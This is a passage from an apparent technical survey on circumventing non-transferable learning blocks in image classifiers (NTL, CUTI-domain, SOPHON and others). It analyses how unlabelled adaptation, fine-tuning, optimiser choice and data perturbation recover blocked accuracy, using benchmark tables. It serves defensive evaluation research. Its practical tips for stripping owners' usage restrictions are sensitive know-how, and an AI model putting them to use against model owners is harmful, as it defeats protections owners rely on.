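Each picture then gets the label of the centroid whose direction is closest to that of its own features. SHOT recomputes the centroids as plain averages over the pictures with each new label, and assigns the labels once more. Liang and colleagues found that further rounds were unnecessary. The full loss is

$$L = L_{ent} + L_{div} - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ln p_{\hat y(x)}(x)\big]$$

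where $\hat y(x)$ is the pseudo-label and $\beta$ is 0.3 in most of their experiments. SHOT updates the pseudo-labels after every epoch, so they can improve as the features do.

### Six pictures that all start in one class

Suppose a blocked model has two classes, cat and dog, and labels all six of the attacker's pictures "cat". Its feature extractor produces two numbers per picture. The attacker doesn't know the true classes.

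| Picture | True class | Features | Probability of cat | Probability of dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | (4, 0) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | cat | (4, 1) | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 3 | cat | (3, 1) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 4 | dog | (2, 2) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 5 | dog | (1, 2) | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 6 | dog | (2, 3) | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The model's accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, but it is less sure about the dogs. SHOT can exploit that difference.

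At the start, the entropy term is 0.46 and the diversity term is −0.52, for a total of −0.06. If the network called all six pictures cats with certainty, both terms would be 0. If it called three of them cats and three dogs with certainty, the entropy term would be 0 and the diversity term −0.69, so minimising the total favours the even split.

To see which pictures move, let $s$ be a picture's cat logit minus its dog logit, $p$ its probability of cat, $\bar p$ the average of that probability, and $n$ the number of pictures. The combined gradient of the two terms is

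$$\frac{\partial (L_{ent}+L_{div})}{\partial s} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left[\ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

The average probability of cat is 0.79. For picture 4, which has a probability of 0.73, the bracket is positive (1.31 − 0.99), so a training step lowers $s$ and moves the picture towards dog. For picture 1, the bracket is negative (1.31 − 2.94), so the step moves the picture further towards cat. The dividing line is now 0.79 instead of 0.5, and all six pictures move in the correct direction.

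The pseudo-labels give the same result. The cat centroid is at (2.85, 1.35), in the direction 25° from the origin, and the dog centroid is at (2.00, 2.06), in the direction 46°. The three cats lie at 0°, 14° and 18°, closer to the cat centroid, and the three dogs lie at 45°, 63° and 56°, closer to the dog centroid. SHOT now trains the feature extractor on six correct labels, although the model initially labelled every picture "cat".

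The same arithmetic shows how a block could make SHOT fail. If all blocked pictures get identical probabilities, $p$ equals $\bar p$ and the entropy and diversity terms cancel. If the probabilities differ slightly but all lie near 0.9999, the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.0001 and the gradient from these terms is tiny. Pseudo-labels can still correct such predictions, because a picture with the pseudo-label "dog" and a 0.9999 probability of cat produces a large cross-entropy gradient. But if the feature extractor also gives every blocked picture the same features, the two centroids coincide and the pseudo-labels carry no information. SHOT needs some information about the true classes in the features or probabilities, even when the top answer is always wrong.

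### What the other five methods change

NRC (neighbourhood reciprocity clustering) trains the model to make the same prediction for each picture as for its nearest neighbours in feature space. It gives more weight to pairs of pictures that are each among the other's nearest neighbours.

CoWA scores how reliable each pseudo-label is, using the model's own probabilities and the way the new images cluster. Images with low scores count for less in training.

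PLUE (Litrico, Del Bue and Morerio, 2023, *Guiding Pseudo-labels with Uncertainty Estimation for Source-free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*) averages the class probabilities of each picture's neighbours and takes the most probable class as the picture's pseudo-label. It weights each label by $e^{-\hat H}$, where $\hat H$ is the entropy of that average divided by its largest possible value. The weight ranges from 1, when the neighbours all predict the same class with certainty, to 0.37, when their average is spread evenly over all classes. PLUE also uses contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of two altered copies of one picture and pushes apart those of different pictures. It makes an exception for pictures that shared a pseudo-label in any of the last few epochs, since they probably belong to the same class.

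AdaContrast, an earlier method, also combines neighbours' predictions with contrastive learning. According to Litrico and colleagues, it gives every pseudo-label equal weight and compares only the current labels to determine which pictures to push apart.

*Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Frozen Multimodal Foundation Model* (Tang, Su and colleagues, 2023) introduces DIFO, which adapts a network using CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text and so can classify pictures from the names of the classes. DIFO keeps CLIP's weights frozen and alternates between two steps. It adjusts the text prompts so that CLIP's predictions share as much information as possible with the network's, then trains the network to follow the adjusted CLIP.

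This makes any gain from DIFO hard to interpret, because the restored answers may come from CLIP. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (2026) compares a successor, DIFO++, with CLIP alone for ordinary models. DIFO++ did better on every task, but a plain average of CLIP's predictions and the original model's differed from CLIP by only 0.9 points on VisDA, so the original model added little to that average. Attacks on blocked models need the same comparison, since an attacker who can download CLIP may have no use for the protected model, but Hong and colleagues' attack table has no row for CLIP alone.

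### The prediction and the benchmark

In the ethics statement of the original NTL paper, Wang and colleagues cited several source-free domain adaptation (DA) methods, including work by Liang and colleagues, and wrote of models trained with NTL that "we believe that these DA approaches will be ineffective". They also suggested that NTL could serve as an attack on such methods, since someone who received an NTL model would be unable to adapt it.

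Hong and colleagues tested this in their 2025 benchmark on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, using VGG-13 networks and giving each attacker 10% of the training set. The table shows accuracy on the permitted domain, then on the blocked domain. CUPI-domain is a later method related to CUTI-domain that also maximises the error on blocked images. The recovered fractions in the last column are relative to a normally trained network, which scored 88.2% on the permitted domain and 65.7% on the blocked domain.

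| Blocked model | No attack | SHOT | CoWA | NRC | PLUE | AdaContrast | DIFO | Most recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 83.9 / 9.9 | 63.0 / 29.6 | 81.1 / 12.4 | 57.7 / 19.8 | 71.5 / 52.8 | 9.4 / 9.8 | 9.2 / 9.2 | 77% (PLUE) |
| CUTI-domain | 85.1 / 10.7 | 35.3 / 34.7 | 84.0 / 12.7 | 39.4 / 35.5 | 76.1 / 63.8 | 9.3 / 10.0 | 9.2 / 9.2 | 97% (PLUE) |
| H-NTL | 87.2 / 9.9 | 86.6 / 41.9 | 87.2 / 10.1 | 87.3 / 12.1 | 85.5 / 20.1 | 86.3 / 12.1 | 85.0 / 42.1 | 58% (DIFO) |
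| SOPHON | 69.5 / 24.8 | 64.8 / 56.7 | 69.2 / 26.1 | 66.6 / 55.6 | 75.5 / 41.1 | 64.5 / 33.4 | 56.3 / 51.3 | 78% (SHOT) |
| CUPI-domain | 85.5 / 11.3 | 85.8 / 11.3 | 85.7 / 11.3 | 86.0 / 12.2 | 82.4 / 43.6 | 47.2 / 11.3 | 48.4 / 10.4 | 59% (PLUE) |

The prediction did not hold in general. PLUE raised the NTL model's accuracy on blocked pictures from 9.9% to 52.8%, higher than the 44.3% that TransNTL reached on the same model with labelled permitted pictures. On CUTI-domain, PLUE came within 2 points of the normal network's accuracy. For each of the five blocks, at least one method recovered more than half of the lost accuracy.

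The prediction held for many individual pairings. Only 13 of the 30 runs raised accuracy on the blocked domain by more than 10 points, and CoWA never raised it by more than 2.5. SHOT recovered about a third of the NTL model's lost accuracy but lowered its accuracy on the permitted domain by 20.9 points. PLUE did not exist in 2021, so an owner who tried the methods available then might have found the prediction roughly right.

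These figures may also hide differences between the two directions. Hong and colleagues average their benchmark results over the domain pairs in a dataset, and the normal network's 88.2% and 65.7% are close to the average of the two directions in their 2024 paper. If the attack results are also averages, SHOT's 29.6% on the NTL model could reflect a clear success in one direction and a failure in the other.

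### Why the pairing matters so much

The ranking of the six methods on ordinary models does not predict their ranking as attacks. PLUE is the best attack but ranked fifth on ordinary models, while CoWA is the weakest attack but ranked second. Tang and colleagues compared the methods on Office-31, a set of 31 kinds of office object, where an unadapted network averaged 78.6%. DIFO reached 92.5%, CoWA 90.3%, NRC 89.4%, SHOT 88.6%, PLUE 85.8% and AdaContrast 81.0%. Against the five blocked models, PLUE gained 31.0 points on average, SHOT 21.5, NRC 13.7, DIFO 11.1, AdaContrast 2.0 and CoWA 1.2.

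Hong and colleagues don't explain the pattern, but the table shows two kinds of failure. In one, hardly anything changes. SHOT left the CUPI-domain model at 11.3% on blocked pictures and changed its permitted accuracy by only 0.3 points, and CoWA never lowered any model's permitted accuracy by more than 2.8 points. This would happen if the blocked pictures all received nearly the same answer, because the losses would then provide little useful signal. CoWA may also give the most weight in training to wrong labels, because it judges a label's reliability partly by the model's own probabilities, which can be very high on wrong answers in a blocked model.

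In the other kind of failure, the attack destroys the model. AdaContrast and DIFO left the NTL and CUTI-domain models with 9% to 10% accuracy on both domains. All four DIFO results are 9.2%, which suggests that the networks assign every picture to the same class, perhaps because training became unstable. DIFO also had outside information about the classes from CLIP, so a lack of information in the blocked model can't fully explain these results. Like the NAD run that ruined an NTL model on VisDA, they are weak evidence of how strong the block is.

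More methods succeeded against SOPHON than against any other defence, with SHOT, NRC and DIFO all raising its accuracy above 50%. Its block was already the weakest before the attack. It scored 24.8% on blocked pictures, compared with about 10% for the others, so more of its first pseudo-labels were correct. SOPHON was designed to resist fine-tuning with labels, not attacks that use unlabelled data.

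PLUE's success is harder to explain. If a picture's neighbours all get the same wrong class with high confidence, PLUE gives that wrong label full weight. Its contrastive learning should also stall at first, because it doesn't push apart pictures that share a pseudo-label, and in a fully blocked model nearly all of them do. AdaContrast has the same problem and gained nothing on the NTL, CUTI-domain or CUPI-domain models. Perhaps PLUE's averages over neighbours keep small differences in probability that reveal the true classes, as in the example with six pictures, or perhaps its training settings happen to suit these networks. Testing PLUE on a blocked model with one part removed at a time would help distinguish between these explanations.

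Some failures may also come from using adaptation methods on networks they weren't designed for. Liang and colleagues trained their original models with batch normalisation, weight normalisation and softened labels, and SHOT's entropy and diversity terms worked best with all three. An attacker can't choose how the owner trains the model, and the VGG-13 networks in the benchmark have no batch normalisation.

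Some of the attacks might do better with more data. Liang and colleagues suggest that SHOT did less well on some parts of Office-31 because it needs a fairly large set of new pictures. In the benchmark, each attacker had only 10% of the training set. Unlabelled pictures are often easy to collect, so a real attacker could have many more.

SHOT's diversity term, like JailNTL's class balance loss, works best when the classes are equally common, as they are in CIFAR-10 and STL-10. A modified version of SHOT can still help when they are not. Liang and colleagues tested one on Office-Home with only 25 of the 65 classes in the new pictures, and average accuracy rose from 62.8% to 79.3%.

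### What the attacker pays in permitted accuracy

Several successful attacks greatly reduced accuracy on the permitted domain. SHOT raised the CUTI-domain model's accuracy on blocked pictures to 34.7% but cut its permitted accuracy from 85.1% to 35.3%, leaving it poor at both. PLUE lowered the same model's permitted accuracy by 9.0 points. No attack lowered H-NTL's permitted accuracy by more than 2.2 points, and PLUE raised SOPHON's by 6.0 points.

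The drop in accuracy on permitted pictures is unsurprising, because SFDA trains only on blocked pictures and its loss has no term that preserves accuracy on permitted ones. The drop often matters little to the attacker, who can keep the original weights for permitted pictures and use the adapted copy for blocked ones. This requires only storage for a second model and the ability to tell the two kinds of picture apart, which someone who has collected a set of blocked pictures usually has.

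The loss matters more if the attacker wants one model for mixed inputs. It also matters in ownership verification, where the blocked pictures carry the owner's secret pattern. A thief who doesn't know the pattern has no such pictures to adapt to, and one who does wants to keep the model's accuracy on clean pictures. SFDA therefore mainly threatens blocks on natural domains.

Choosing the right method is a more serious problem. Without labels, an attacker can spot a collapsed model because nearly all its predictions fall into one class, but can't easily tell that DIFO's model is more accurate on H-NTL (42.1%) than PLUE's (20.1%). Labelling 100 pictures by hand would settle this, since the typical error of an accuracy measured on 100 pictures is about 5 points. An attacker who runs all six methods and spends an hour or so labelling can therefore reach the highest figure for each block in the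 table.

The protected model probably contributed to these recoveries. Unlabelled pictures contain no class names, so SHOT, NRC and PLUE must get the link between a group of pictures and the word "cat" from the model. But an attacker could also get that link from a public ImageNet classifier, which already recognises many animals and vehicles and whose classes could be matched to these ten. The benchmark doesn't test how well such a classifier would do after the same adaptation.

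### Knowledge of classes that the attacker never collected

Recent work on ordinary models suggests that adaptation can carry over even classes missing from the attacker's pictures. Devalapally, Jain and colleagues (2026) adapted a model to pictures from a new domain, leaving out three classes, and then tested it on those classes in that domain. An owner might want the model to lose such classes for privacy. One of their examples is a land-use model that should not recognise airports once someone adapts it to another region.

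| Dataset | Adaptation method | Classes present in the new pictures | Missing classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | SF(DA)² | 75.8 | 58.1 |
| | SHOT | 73.7 | 24.7 |
| Office-31 | SF(DA)² | 76.8 | 90.1 |
| | SHOT | 76.0 | 68.0 |
| DomainNet (126 classes) | SF(DA)² | 67.7 | 38.7 |
| | SHOT | 67.8 | 39.6 |

SF(DA)², a newer method than SHOT, groups the new pictures by their features. A model that had never seen the three classes scored 0% on them after the same adaptation, so the knowledge of those classes must have come from the original model. Devalapally and colleagues didn't use blocked models, and their models may have recognised the missing classes in the new domain before adaptation. It is still unknown whether adapting a model blocked by NTL to pictures of seven classes would also restore the other three. If it did, the attacker would not need pictures of every class.

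Devalapally and colleagues also propose a way to stop the leak. During adaptation, their method generates artificial pictures that the model confidently assigns to an unwanted class, then trains the model on a corrected label that sets the probability of that class to zero and scales up the others. For example, if airport is the unwanted class and the model gives a picture 0.80 for airport, 0.15 for housing and 0.05 for forest, the new label is 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Accuracy on the missing classes fell to 0% on all three datasets, while accuracy on the other classes stayed within about 2 points of the SF(DA)² results.

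The forgetting step protects people who want an adapted model to forget certain classes, such as a hospital that must not keep a mental health diagnosis in its model. It doesn't help the owner of a blocked model, because whoever adapts the model has to run the step, and an attacker would skip it.

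## How much does a small labelled sample from the blocked domain recover?

An attacker who labels some blocked pictures can fine-tune the blocked model on the task they want it to do, without pseudo-labels or disguises. The attacker uses the same cross-entropy loss as FTAL but computes it on blocked pictures. The model gets most of these wrong, so the errors are large, unlike in FTAL.

### Four versions of the attack

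The attacker chooses whether to keep the model's last layer or reset it to random weights, and whether to train the whole network or only that layer. In the usual names for the four combinations, "FC" stands for the last, fully connected layer.

| Name | Last layer at the start | What the attacker trains |
|---|---|---|
| direct-FC | Kept | Last layer only |
| initFC-FC | Reset | Last layer only |
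| direct-all | Kept | Whole network |
| initFC-all | Reset | Whole network |

Training only the last layer takes little compute, but it works only if the features below that layer still differ between classes. If every blocked picture produces the same features, the network gives cats and ships the same logits, whatever the last layer's weights are. Training the whole network can also rebuild the features.

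Resetting the last layer removes the confident wrong answers. A randomly initialised ten-class layer gives each class a probability of roughly 0.1, so the loss starts at about 2.3, compared with 9.2 when the correct class has a probability of 0.0001. Resetting the layer also lets the attacker choose new classes.

In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran three of the four versions against NTL. They trained CAFormer, an image network with 53.9 million weights, on ImageNette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes) and blocked CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 epochs of fine-tuning.

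| Starting model | direct-all | initFC-FC | initFC-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 84.8 | 44.5 | 85.1 |
| NTL | 84.4 | 56.2 | 86.7 |
| SOPHON | 15.2 | 10.4 | 13.3 |

A fresh network trained on the same data reached 62.7%. The NTL block therefore barely reduced the attacker's final accuracy. It did briefly delay direct-all, which reached only 11.7% after one epoch but 72.5% after five. Wang and colleagues had added the feature term to the NTL objective to prevent easy repairs of the last layers, yet here the last-layer repair worked better on the NTL model than on the unprotected one. Perhaps NTL training, which included CIFAR-10 pictures, made their features easier to tell apart.

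Deng and colleagues write that they gave the attacker in this test half of the blocked training set, which is 25,000 pictures for CIFAR-10, not a small sample. The number of training steps they report fits the full 50,000 pictures better, since 20 epochs in batches of 50 took 20,000 steps.

### The most a defender can ask

SOPHON aims for non-fine-tunable learning, in which fine-tuning the protected model on the blocked domain takes at least as much effort as training a new model from scratch. It aims no higher because an attacker with labelled pictures can always discard the protected model and train another one, and no change to the released weights can make that harder.

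A defence can at most remove the attacker's head start over training from scratch. In the CAFormer test, fine-tuning the unprotected model gave 84.8% and training from scratch gave 62.7%, a difference of about 22 points. Deng and colleagues count any result between those two figures as a partial success for the attacker.

The from-scratch network started from random weights rather than public ImageNet weights, which makes the defence look more useful than it may be. Blocking a released model helps mainly when that model offers something other public models lack.

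### How SOPHON simulates the attacker

The SOPHON objective resembles the NTL one, but it measures the blocked loss after fine-tuning:

$$\min_\theta\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{blocked},\;\phi\sim\Phi}\big[L(\phi(f_\theta(x)))\big]\;+\;\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{permitted}}\big[L(f_\theta(x))\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is one way of fine-tuning the model, $\Phi$ is the collection of ways that the owner considers, and $\mu$ is the weight on permitted performance. Fine-tuning has no simple formula, so SOPHON runs it. The idea comes from model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for starting weights that learn new tasks quickly. SOPHON looks for starting weights that learn one task badly. Each round of training works as follows:

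1. Copy the current model and choose a fine-tuning setting at random. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, ranges from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$, and the batch size from 50 to 250. The copy keeps its last layer or gets a new one.
2. Fine-tune the whole copy on blocked pictures for 50 steps with Adam.
3. After each step, measure a suppression loss on other blocked pictures. This loss is low when the copy performs badly.
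4. Add up the 50 losses and change the weights of the original model to reduce the total.
5. Train the original model for one step on permitted pictures with cross-entropy.

To protect one model, Deng and colleagues ran 800 rounds on three A100 graphics cards, with one simulated attacker per card, for a total of 120,000 simulated steps.

Step 4 uses a shortcut to avoid computing second derivatives. If the attacker's step changes a single weight from $w$ to $w' = w - \eta L'(w)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small change in $w$ changes $w'$ by $1 - \eta L''(w)$ times as much. SOPHON treats this factor as 1. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and $L''$ is 2, the true factor is 0.8, and after 50 steps it is $0.8^{50}$, or about 0.00001. In a loss shaped like a simple bowl, the starting point would hardly matter by then, so no choice of starting weights could resist long fine-tuning. SOPHON therefore depends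 on finding a place where training gets stuck, which it describes as a local optimum that is hard to escape.

### Losses that settle down

Raising the ordinary cross-entropy on blocked pictures is unstable because its gradient grows as the answers get worse. Deng and colleagues show five runs in which the loss diverged, jumped abruptly or stopped being a number. NTL avoids this by capping the blocked loss. SOPHON instead replaces it with one of two losses that have a minimum to settle at:

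$$L_{ICE} = -\ln(1-p_y), \qquad L_{KLU} = -\sum_{k=1}^{C}\frac{1}{C}\ln(C\,p_k)$$

Inverse cross-entropy (ICE) depends on $p_y$, the probability of the correct class. The loss is 2.30 when $p_y$ is 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.01. Its gradient on the correct logit equals $p_y$, so it shrinks as the model gets worse. The other loss, KLU, is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the $C$ classes. Its gradient on each logit is $p_k - 1/C$, which reaches zero when a ten-class model gives every class a probability of 0.1. Deng and colleagues saw no instability in more than 200 training runs with these losses.

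ICE needs labels and suppresses only one task, so an owner could stop a model from classifying faces by race but leave it able to classify them by gender. KLU needs no labels and suppresses every classification task on those pictures.

### Optimisers that got through

Deng and colleagues usually attacked with Momentum, an optimiser that averages recent gradients but does not rescale them for each weight. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning with Momentum, SOPHON kept blocked accuracy low across five blocked datasets and five kinds of network. The highest blocked accuracies were 19.6%, on SVHN, and 18.0%, for a VGG network with CIFAR-10 blocked. A network would also score 19.6% on SVHN by labelling every picture with the most common digit.

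Changing the optimiser mattered much more. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the starting model was the CAFormer network trained on ImageNette.

| Optimiser | From scratch, 20 epochs | Unprotected, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2 | 85.0 | 10.6 | not reported |
| Nesterov | 62.6 | 84.9 | 10.4 | not reported |
| Adagrad | 64.2 | 84.6 | 22.2 | 49.8 |
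| Adadelta | 64.4 | 87.3 | 56.4 | 78.8 |
| Adam | 63.5 | 89.9 | 50.2 | 75.6 |

Adagrad and Adadelta, like Adam, divide each step by a measure of the size of past gradients. If SOPHON leaves the model in a region where gradients are tiny, Momentum will barely change the weights, while these three can still take useful steps. That would explain the pattern, though Deng and colleagues don't test this explanation.

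They undersell the attack by describing the 50-epoch results as slightly better than training from scratch, at about ten times the effort. Relative to the 20-epoch baselines, Adadelta regained 63% of the head start and Adam 46%. This took 40 to 50 epochs instead of three or four, which is still little compute for a network of this size. Adam is also the optimiser that SOPHON simulates, but the simulated attacker stopped after 50 steps, while the real one took about 12,500.

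The tests of batch size and learning rate used Momentum. SOPHON's final accuracy was between 8.1% and 9.9% across the five batch sizes, and between 0.9% and 10.0% at learning rates from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$. The accuracies near 1% are odd, because a ten-class network that ignored the picture would score about 10%. A network that is wrong 99% of the time must have some information about which class is correct, and ICE rewards avoiding that class. If those figures are right, an attacker could check whether the correct class is usually the one with the lowest probability.

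At a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, SOPHON's accuracy after 20 epochs was 39.2 ± 34.8% (mean ± standard deviation over five random seeds). Two runs at about 80% and three at about 10% would give a similar mean and standard deviation, so some runs probably escaped the block completely and others did not improve. An attacker would keep one of the successful runs, so the mean understates the risk.

The unprotected model was just as erratic in the same row, at 41.9 ± 31.9%. Deng and colleagues note that a learning rate of $10^{-2}$ is too high for reliable fine-tuning of this network, so the row is weak evidence of how much SOPHON adds. SOPHON also did not prevent some runs from succeeding. Adagrad's result at 50 epochs, 49.8 ± 32.4%, has a similar spread.

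### A separate test with a tenth of the data

In the 2025 benchmark, Hong and colleagues ran all four versions against five blocking methods on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. The attacker had labelled images from the blocked domain, equal in number to 10% of the training set, and trained for up to 50 epochs. The table gives accuracy on the permitted domain, then on the blocked domain.

| Blocked model | No attack | direct-FC | initFC-FC | direct-all | initFC-all | Most recovered |
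|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 83.9 / 9.9 | 64.2 / 10.2 | 33.9 / 9.6 | 13.9 / 17.6 | 23.9 / 37.8 | 50% |
| CUTI-domain | 85.1 / 10.7 | 38.0 / 10.6 | 30.2 / 9.7 | 10.1 / 8.8 | 13.3 / 15.9 | 9% |
| H-NTL | 87.2 / 9.9 | 87.1 / 10.0 | 19.1 / 9.7 | 84.7 / 53.3 | 19.0 / 10.4 | 78% |
| SOPHON | 69.5 / 24.8 | 70.5 / 24.5 | 21.6 / 16.8 | 68.0 / 72.9 | 59.0 / 68.5 | 118% |
| CUPI-domain | 86.0 / 11.3 | 78.6 / 11.0 | 21.8 / 12.1 | 51.9 / 58.4 | 41.2 / 53.1 | 87% |

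SOPHON, the only one of the five trained against simulated fine-tuning, recovered the most accuracy on the blocked domain. Direct-all raised its accuracy there from 24.8% to 72.9%, above the 65.7% of the supervised reference, which never trained on blocked pictures. SOPHON lost only 1.6 points of accuracy on the permitted domain, so the attacker had one model that worked on both.

Training only the last layer recovered no performance for any of the methods. This would be expected if the features of blocked pictures no longer differ by class in a way that a single layer can use. CUTI-domain and H-NTL gave the same result, although neither has a feature term in its objective. Training with a loss on the outputs alone still changes every layer, and can apparently scramble the features as well.

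Even before the attack, the SOPHON model in the benchmark was much weaker than the ones its designers built. Besides its leaky block, it had lost 18.7 points of permitted accuracy relative to the normal network. Several differences could explain this:

- ImageNette and CIFAR-10 contain mostly different objects, so SOPHON could damage one task without touching the other. In the benchmark, the model has to recognise a truck in CIFAR-10 and fail to recognise one in STL-10, which is a more direct conflict.
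- The benchmark used VGG-13 without batch normalisation. VGG was also the weakest network in Deng and colleagues' tests, where SOPHON cut its permitted accuracy from 95.4% to 91.2%.
- SOPHON needs a great deal of training. Hong and colleagues call its demands extreme, but limited every method to 50 epochs, which may not have been enough.

Hong and colleagues' implementation of SOPHON did work on some datasets, where blocked accuracy before any attack was 9.9% (digits) and 10.9% (VisDA). But they ran their attacks only on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, where the block was already poor. Their 72.9% is therefore evidence about how hard SOPHON is to apply well, and weaker evidence about a well-trained SOPHON model. The 78.8% that SOPHON's own designers reached with Adadelta is better evidence about a well-trained model.

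### When fine-tuning ruins the model

NTL and CUTI-domain appeared much stronger in the same benchmark. No version of the attack took CUTI-domain above 15.9% on blocked pictures, and the best result on NTL was 37.8%. The table alone can't rule out that both methods resist the attack.

The permitted accuracies suggest instead that the training run failed. After direct-all, CUTI-domain scored 10.1% on the permitted domain and 8.8% on the blocked one, both about chance. Training only on blocked pictures normally lowers permitted accuracy somewhat, but it should at least raise accuracy on the blocked pictures.

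A high starting loss could cause such a failure. Blocked models can be confidently wrong, which makes the first gradients very large. VGG-13 uses units that output zero for negative inputs, and a few oversized steps can leave many of them stuck at zero, where they pass on no gradient. Without batch normalisation to rescale the signals, the network may not recover. Resetting the last layer lowers the starting loss, and it helped with NTL (37.8% against 17.6%) and slightly with CUTI-domain. But it made H-NTL far worse, so the starting loss doesn't explain everything.

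Two other results suggest that an attacker could do better. NTL reached 84.4% in Deng and colleagues' test, with a different network and far more data. On the benchmark's CUTI-domain model, TransNTL reached 61.0% without any pictures from the blocked domain, and PLUE reached 63.8% without labels. An attacker with labelled pictures can ignore the labels and run PLUE, so a labelled attack's score of 15.9% is not the most that such an attacker could recover.

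Hong and colleagues don't report the attacker's accuracy on the training sample or how the results vary with the learning rate, either of which would help show whether the resistance is real. If the network could fit the sample with a lower learning rate, or one that starts small and rises, the apparent resistance would be an artefact of the settings. If a network trained from scratch with the same settings also collapsed, the problem would lie in the attack. An owner might still welcome a model that collapses under careless fine-tuning, but the attacker keeps a copy of the original weights and can try again.

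### Attackers the designers did not simulate

SOPHON's tests raise the general worry that defences trained against a simulated attacker may stop only that attacker. Research on model immunization, a more recent name for much the same goal, has now tested this directly. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked four methods newer than SOPHON, changing the attacker's data, the fine-tuning settings or the starting weights one at a time. They cite SOPHON but don't attack it, so the 2025 benchmark still seems to be its main outside test.

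Two of the four methods protect image classifiers against an attacker who trains a new last layer on fixed features, as in initFC-FC. One is CONDNUM, from *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025). The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the loss. When $\kappa$ is large, a learning rate small enough for the steep directions makes slow progress along the shallow ones. For gradient descent on a suitable bowl-shaped loss, the squared distance to the best weights after $t$ steps is at most $(1-1/\kappa)^t$ times its starting value. After 100 steps, that limit is 0.00003 of the starting value for $\kappa = 10$ and 0.90 for $\kappa = 1{,}000$.

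The other method is CLAMP, which reshapes the model so that even long fine-tuning on the blocked task makes little progress. To attack both methods, Li and colleagues altered the attacker's own training pictures. They used the model's gradients to search for pixel changes of at most 1 or 2 parts in 255 that spread out the features and helped the new layer learn. The gap in the table is the percentage by which a protected model falls short of an unprotected one given the same pictures. Accuracies are averages over several points in training.

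| Method and blocked dataset | Unprotected, plain attack | Protected, plain attack | Protected, altered pictures | Gap, plain attack | Gap, altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONDNUM, Food-101 | 47.7 | 45.5 | 46.5 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| CONDNUM, Flowers-102 | 75.2 | 71.2 | 75.9 | 5.6 | −1.4 |
| CLAMP, Food-101 | 29.5 | 28.0 | 33.1 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| CLAMP, Flowers-102 | 42.7 | 33.5 | 39.3 | 20.6 | 4.8 |

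Most of these gaps were already small, so there was little protection to remove. Random noise of the same size did not help the attacker much, so the attack needs the weights. After the attack, CONDNUM still had a gap of 26.6% on VMMRdb-196, a set of car photographs, and CLAMP still had a gap of 17.0% on Stanford Cars.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that the formula above gives only an upper limit on the remaining distance, so a limit that falls slowly doesn't prove that training is slow. The loss can still drop quickly if the gradients near the released weights are large. Their method for language models therefore also flattens the loss near those weights, and they report that it resists attackers with varied training settings. However, their proof covers only plain gradient descent, and Adam and Adadelta compensate for the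 small gradients that flattening produces.

The learning rate matters a great deal for image generators. Li and colleagues fine-tuned protected generators to imitate five artists. Raising the learning rate from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ cut the gap between protected and unprotected models from 17.6–23.6% to 0.8–5.1% for IMMA, one protection method. For MIMA, which blocks several artists at once, the average gap fell from 20.8% to −5.3%, so the protected model learned the styles better than an unprotected one.

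They also weakened the block by multiplying some weights in each attention layer by 10 and dividing others by 10, which kept the outputs the same but changed how fine-tuning moved the layer. With IMMA, this cut the gap for the painter Thomas Kinkade from 18.4% to 4.8%. A similar rescaling is possible between the layers of a VGG network and would be an easy way to test SOPHON.

An owner who knows about these changes can try to simulate them during training. Li and colleagues trained IMMA against five prompts instead of one, but rewording the attacker's prompts still reduced the gap for every artist, to between 4.4% and 12.8%. Training against the attacker's actual learning rate did not restore the protection either.

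## Which methods hold once every attack is tried?

Each kind of attack beats some blocking methods and fails against others, so testing a method against one kind shows little about how it would fare against a thief who can choose among them. Hong and colleagues ran all the kinds on the same models in NTLBench, the benchmark in their 2025 survey. Of the ten blocking methods in the survey, the original papers had tested three against fine-tuning on permitted data, three others against fine-tuning on blocked data, and the remaining four against neither.

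### 43,500 possible experiments and 75 published results

NTLBench contains the five blocking methods that had public code: NTL, CUTI-domain, H-NTL, SOPHON and CUPI-domain. It supports nine image datasets, five families of network and 15 attacks, which fall into three groups by the data they need:

- Labelled permitted pictures: four versions of plain fine-tuning, plus TransNTL, which trains the model to treat noisy and blurred copies of a picture like the original.
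- Labelled blocked pictures: the same four versions of plain fine-tuning.
- Unlabelled blocked pictures: six SFDA methods.

The datasets have two to six domains each, which gives 116 ways to permit one domain and block another. With 5 methods, 5 network families and 15 attacks, that makes 43,500 experiments. Hong and colleagues report 40,000 or more. Their published attack results cover one dataset (CIFAR-10 with STL-10), one network (VGG-13 without batch normalisation) and one data budget (10% of the training set). That is 75 combinations of method and attack, or 150 experiments (0.3% of the total) if each figure averages both choices of permitted domain.

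In an early version of the paper, they promised further results online for other networks, other amounts of data and blocks on transfer between tasks. In the version accepted for IJCAI 2025, they dropped that promise and released the code. Anyone can therefore run the remaining experiments, but no other group seems to have published results from the code.

### Some blocks ruin the model before anyone attacks it

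The results without attacks cover more datasets, because Hong and colleagues trained every method on all nine. They paired each domain only with the next one in the list, which gives at most 35 of the 116 pairs, and averaged the results within each dataset. The table gives permitted accuracy, then blocked accuracy.

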